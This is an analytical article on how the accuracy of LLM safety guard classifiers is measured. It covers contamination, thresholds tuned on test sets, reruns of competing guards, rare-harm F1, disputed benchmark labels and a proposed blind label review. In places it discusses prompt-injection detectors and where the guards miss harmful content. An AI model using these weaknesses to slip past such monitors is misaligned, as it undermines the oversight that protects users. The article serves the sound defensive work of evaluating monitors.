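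Young suspects that some guards were trained on public test items, but accepts that the study can't prove it. Young also meant the new prompts to be hard, and chose styles that seemed likely to succeed. With only 145 prompts, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 8 points. Some labels are debatable too. One printed example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guard seems right to let it through.

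Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, but it had little accuracy to lose, since it flags about 34% of harmless prompts and catches only half of the harmful ones. Young's suggestion that it may be a better choice than the leaders where new attacks are likely therefore seems wrong. The model's successor, version 3.3, catches about as many of the new harmful prompts and flags only 12% of harmless ones. The size of the drop helps in judging the public score, but an operator choosing a guard should compare results on the new items.

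To tell whether a guard scores lower on new prompts because of contamination or because the prompts are harder, an evaluator could write two new sets. One would use the same topics and labeling rules as the public benchmark, and the other would be deliberately hard. A guard that does well on the first set and badly on the second has trouble with hard prompts. If its score falls on both, it probably learned the benchmark's prompts and not how to classify new ones.

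### Responses that are rarely harmful

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this test for output guards. Seven open models answered the same 6,000 prompts, and an LLM judge labeled each answer harmful or safe. The test split has 6,998 prompt-response pairs, of which 3.56% are harmful, a rate much closer to that of live traffic than most benchmarks have.

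| Classifier, shown the prompt and response | F1 as released | F1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LAYA | 0.110 | 0.654 |
| DeBERTa-v3 injection detector | 0.145 | 0.695 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.250 | 0.807 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.445 | 0.675 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.596 | 0.655 |

The scores in the middle column are low partly because two of the classifiers were built to read prompts and because F1 falls when harm is rare. If half the responses had been harmful and the error rates had stayed the same, WildGuard would have had an F1 of about 0.83. Its average on the six public response sets is 0.81, so its published performance holds up well here. Llama Guard 3 would have had an F1 of 0.59, compared with a public average of 0.71, so the rarity of harm explains only part of its drop.

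A difference in definitions may explain some of that drop. The judge assessed whether a response complied with a malicious intent, and many of the malicious prompts were attempts to override the model's instructions. Llama Guard's categories cover harms such as violence and weapons, so a response that goes along with an override attempt but contains nothing dangerous falls outside them.

The fine-tuned scores, from 0.65 to 0.81, need a separate outside check. The training and test pairs share no prompts, and the team chose each threshold on separate validation data, which is good practice. But both sets came from the same four prompt collections and the same seven models, and the same LLM judge labeled them. In a sample of 1,050 pairs, the judge called 163 harmful, one human labeler called 161 harmful, and another called 103 harmful. A classifier that has learned the judge's standard would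 raise many more false alarms when scored against the second person's labels.

### Thresholds chosen on the test

Lenin and colleagues report choosing HaloGuard 2.0's two thresholds by searching in steps of 0.025 on the same six benchmarks they used to score it. To measure how much this inflated the score, they split each benchmark randomly in half, chose the thresholds on one half and scored the guard on the other. They then swapped the halves, and repeated the process with a second random split. The average F1 was 83.3, compared with 83.6 when they chose the thresholds and scored the guard on the same data.

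The loss is small because two thresholds chosen on thousands of responses can't overfit much, but it is large enough to erase HaloGuard 2.0's 0.06-point lead over Qwen3Guard. Both halves also contain items on which errors inspired the corrective training data, so the 83.3 figure corrects only for the choice of thresholds.

The team also found that choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark would add about three points. They rightly didn't, because there is no way to tell in deployment which benchmark a response resembles. Operators can treat the three points as a rough estimate of what they lose by keeping a developer's threshold instead of choosing one on their own traffic.

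The choice of threshold can matter far more when there is little data. Neves and colleagues built GuardNet to detect prompts that attack an LLM, and tested it on 50 prompts of their own. F1 was 0.77 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65. On 200 new prompts, half of them harmful, the best F1 at any threshold was 0.71, and at that threshold GuardNet flagged 53% of the harmless prompts. Flagging all 200 would have scored 0.67. Even the 0.71 is biased upward, because the team chose the threshold using the same 200 prompts.

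A reader should look for which data the developer used to choose the threshold, as well as its value. If the developer chose it on the test set, the remedy is to keep the threshold fixed and run the classifier once on new items. This check matters most when the developer claims zero misses.

### Scores for competing guards

A developer may tune the threshold for its own classifier but leave competitors at their defaults. In the GuardNet comparison, the competing detector protectai-v2 has an F1 of 0.00 on the 200 new prompts. The paper describes the scores as the best from trying every threshold, but on a balanced set the lowest threshold flags every prompt and gives an F1 of 0.67, so the 0.00 must come from a fixed threshold. The areas under the ROC curve, which don't depend on a threshold, are much closer, at 0.75 for GuardNet and 0.60 for protectai-v2.

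Neves and colleagues take the 0.00 as a sign of memorization, because the same detector scored a perfect 1.00 on their 50 prompts. A simpler explanation is that the detector looks for instructions that try to hijack a model, and a plain request for something harmful may not contain any.

Other developers, such as Lenin and colleagues, copy competitors' scores from earlier reports. Hoover and colleagues instead reran several guards, so their scores can be compared with the copied ones. All scores below are F1 on responses, and the copied ones come from the Qwen Team's report.

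| Test set | WildGuard, copied | WildGuard, rerun | NemoGuard, copied | NemoGuard, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 86.3 | 86.0 | 81.4 | 69.4 |
| SafeRLHF | 64.2 | 63.6 | 57.6 | 53.9 |
| BeaverTails | 84.4 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 77.1 |
| XSTest | 94.7 | 93.2 | 86.2 | 88.2 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 83.2 | 83.0 | 87.6 | 80.6 |
| WildGuardTest | 75.4 | 74.2 | 77.5 | 64.5 |

WildGuard's reported and rerun scores agree to within 1.5 points on every set, which shows that reproduction is possible. NemoGuard, an NVIDIA guard, scores up to 13 points lower in the rerun. Hoover and colleagues say they reproduced every result NemoGuard's developers reported except the 77.5 on WildGuardTest. They found that some outputs contained a verdict on the user's prompt but none on the response.

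It isn't clear who is responsible for the missing field. Hoover and colleagues asked NemoGuard for a verdict on both messages, but the output format they specified has a field only for the response. They also added a category for breaking company rules. Either change might have caused errors in a model trained on a fixed format. NemoGuard's score on this set was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points over three runs, compared with 0.07 for DynaGuard.

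In Young's study, Nemotron-Safety-8B wrote an ordinary chatbot reply instead of a verdict 13.6% of the time. An operator would face the same missing verdicts in a product. Counting them as safe lets harm through, counting them as harmful blocks good answers, and leaving them out of the test hides the problem. Evaluators should report how often the guard gave no usable answer and how they counted those cases.

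Copied scores matter most when a lead depends on them, as HaloGuard 2.0's lead on SafeRLHF does. Published scores for Qwen3Guard on that set vary by more than that lead, so HaloGuard's developers should run the two best competitors on the same 5,978 responses.

The easiest check is whether a report's own results agree. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes the same team's earlier guard for prompts, gives two sets of error rates for its larger model. One table has 4.7% false alarms and 7.7% misses, and another has 3.5% and 9.6%. According to one passage, the larger model mainly reduces misses, but according to another, it mainly improves precision.

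### What an outside comparison adds

Evaluators who aren't selling any of the guards have less reason to favor one. Harsh and colleagues compared 14 open guards, and many did far worse than on the usual benchmarks. The middle column below shows average F1 scores on seven public sets of prompts. Lenin and colleagues collected these scores from other reports.

| Guard | Average F1, seven public sets | F1, outside comparison |
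|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 85.6 | 75.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 85.8 | 73.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.9 | 46.8 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 88.1 | 38.0 |

The guard with the highest public average has the lowest score in the outside comparison. The makeup of the test explains much of this, so the low score doesn't necessarily show that the developer exaggerated. About 85% of the prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text with automated toxicity scores. GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught only 20% of the toxic items in that collection, compared with 81% of the requests from HarmBench and 83% of those from StrongREJECT, another set of forbidden requests. Llama Guard 4 caught 22%, 92% and 93%, respectively.

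These guards mostly look for requests for dangerous help, not insults. The HaloGuard team leaves a multilingual version of the same collection out of its tests for this reason. An operator of a children's chatbot might still want a guard that catches insults, and the low scores are the relevant ones for that operator.

Qwen3Guard had the highest recall overall and caught all 103 HarmBench requests, but it missed 70 of the 154 from StrongREJECT. Five other guards missed none of those 154. An operator considering Qwen3Guard should rerun the StrongREJECT prompts before trusting either result.

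Outside evaluators' choices can also affect a classifier's score. Harsh and colleagues told GuardReasoner to answer in one word, although its developers built it to reason first, and it caught only 51% of harmful prompts. When Hoover and colleagues switched off the reasoning in a larger version of GuardReasoner, its average score on six response sets fell from 81.5 to 75.1. Harsh and colleagues also tested only prompts, not LLM outputs.

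### When developers say the labels are wrong

Developers can reasonably answer many of these complaints by saying that benchmark labels are often wrong. The HaloGuard 1.0 team reviewed 1,420 of its guard's apparent errors on English prompts against its own written policy, which it calls a constitution. It judged 731 to be labeling mistakes, 648 to be real errors and 41 to be unclear. It attributed 77% of the apparent misses to wrong labels, but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. With the corrected labels, the smaller model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, and its F1 rose from 0.909 to 0.953.

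Some of the examples are convincing. "Tell me a joke about men" and a request for a plan for world domination both count as harmful in the benchmarks, but most operators wouldn't care if a guard let them through. The team also accepted 97% of the false alarms as its own fault, which counts in its favor.

But the team was reviewing its own model against the policy it had used to train that model. When a benchmark and that policy differ on a sexist comedy routine, calling the benchmark's label a mistake assumes that the policy is right. For HaloGuard 2.0, the team reviewed 3,107 errors on responses and counted policy disagreements separately. It attributed 19.4% of the errors to wrong labels, 18.1% to policy disagreements and 66.6% to the guard, with some errors in two groups. The two reviews covered different data and models, so they aren't directly comparable, but some of the 77% might have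 been counted as policy disagreements if the first review had included that category.

A larger problem is that the team reviewed only failures. If annotators label too many harmless prompts as harmful, the guard will have flagged some of those prompts as well, and the test counts each one as a correct catch. With the right label it would be a false alarm. In an invented test with 1,000 prompts labeled harmful and 1,000 labeled safe, the guard starts with roughly HaloGuard 1.0's original error rates:

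| Labels corrected | Miss rate | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 / 1,000 = 9.5% | 43 / 1,000 = 4.3% | 0.93 |
| 65 of the 95 misses | 30 / 935 = 3.2% | 43 / 1,065 = 4.0% | 0.96 |
| Those 65, and 45 of the 905 catches | 30 / 890 = 3.4% | 88 / 1,110 = 7.9% | 0.94 |

Correcting the labels on only the misses makes both error rates look better. If 5% of the catches are mislabeled in the same way, the false alarm rate nearly doubles and most of the gain in F1 disappears. The team also corrected only its own guard's score, although the same wrong labels presumably lowered competing guards' scores too.

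A blind review could settle the question:

1. An outside group draws a random sample of about 100 misses, 100 false alarms, 300 catches and 300 safe items that the guard let through.
2. It mixes them and removes the benchmark's label, the guard's verdict and the names of both.
3. Two reviewers who don't work for the developer label each item independently, once under the benchmark's written policy and once under the guard's. They can mark an item as unclear, and a third reviewer settles disagreements.
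4. The group estimates the share of wrong labels in each of the four groups, scales the results up to the full test set and recalculates both error rates.
5. It does the same for at least one competing guard.

At a minute per item for each reviewer, 800 items take about 27 hours in total. If 77% of the labels on the misses are wrong, reviewing 100 misses would estimate that share to within about 8 points, which is enough to distinguish it from 50%. If the reviewers reject most of the labels on the misses and almost none on the catches, the developer was right, and operators should believe the lower miss rate. If they reject labels only under the guard's policy, the benchmark and the developer use different definitions of harm, and each operator has to decide which one fits its product.
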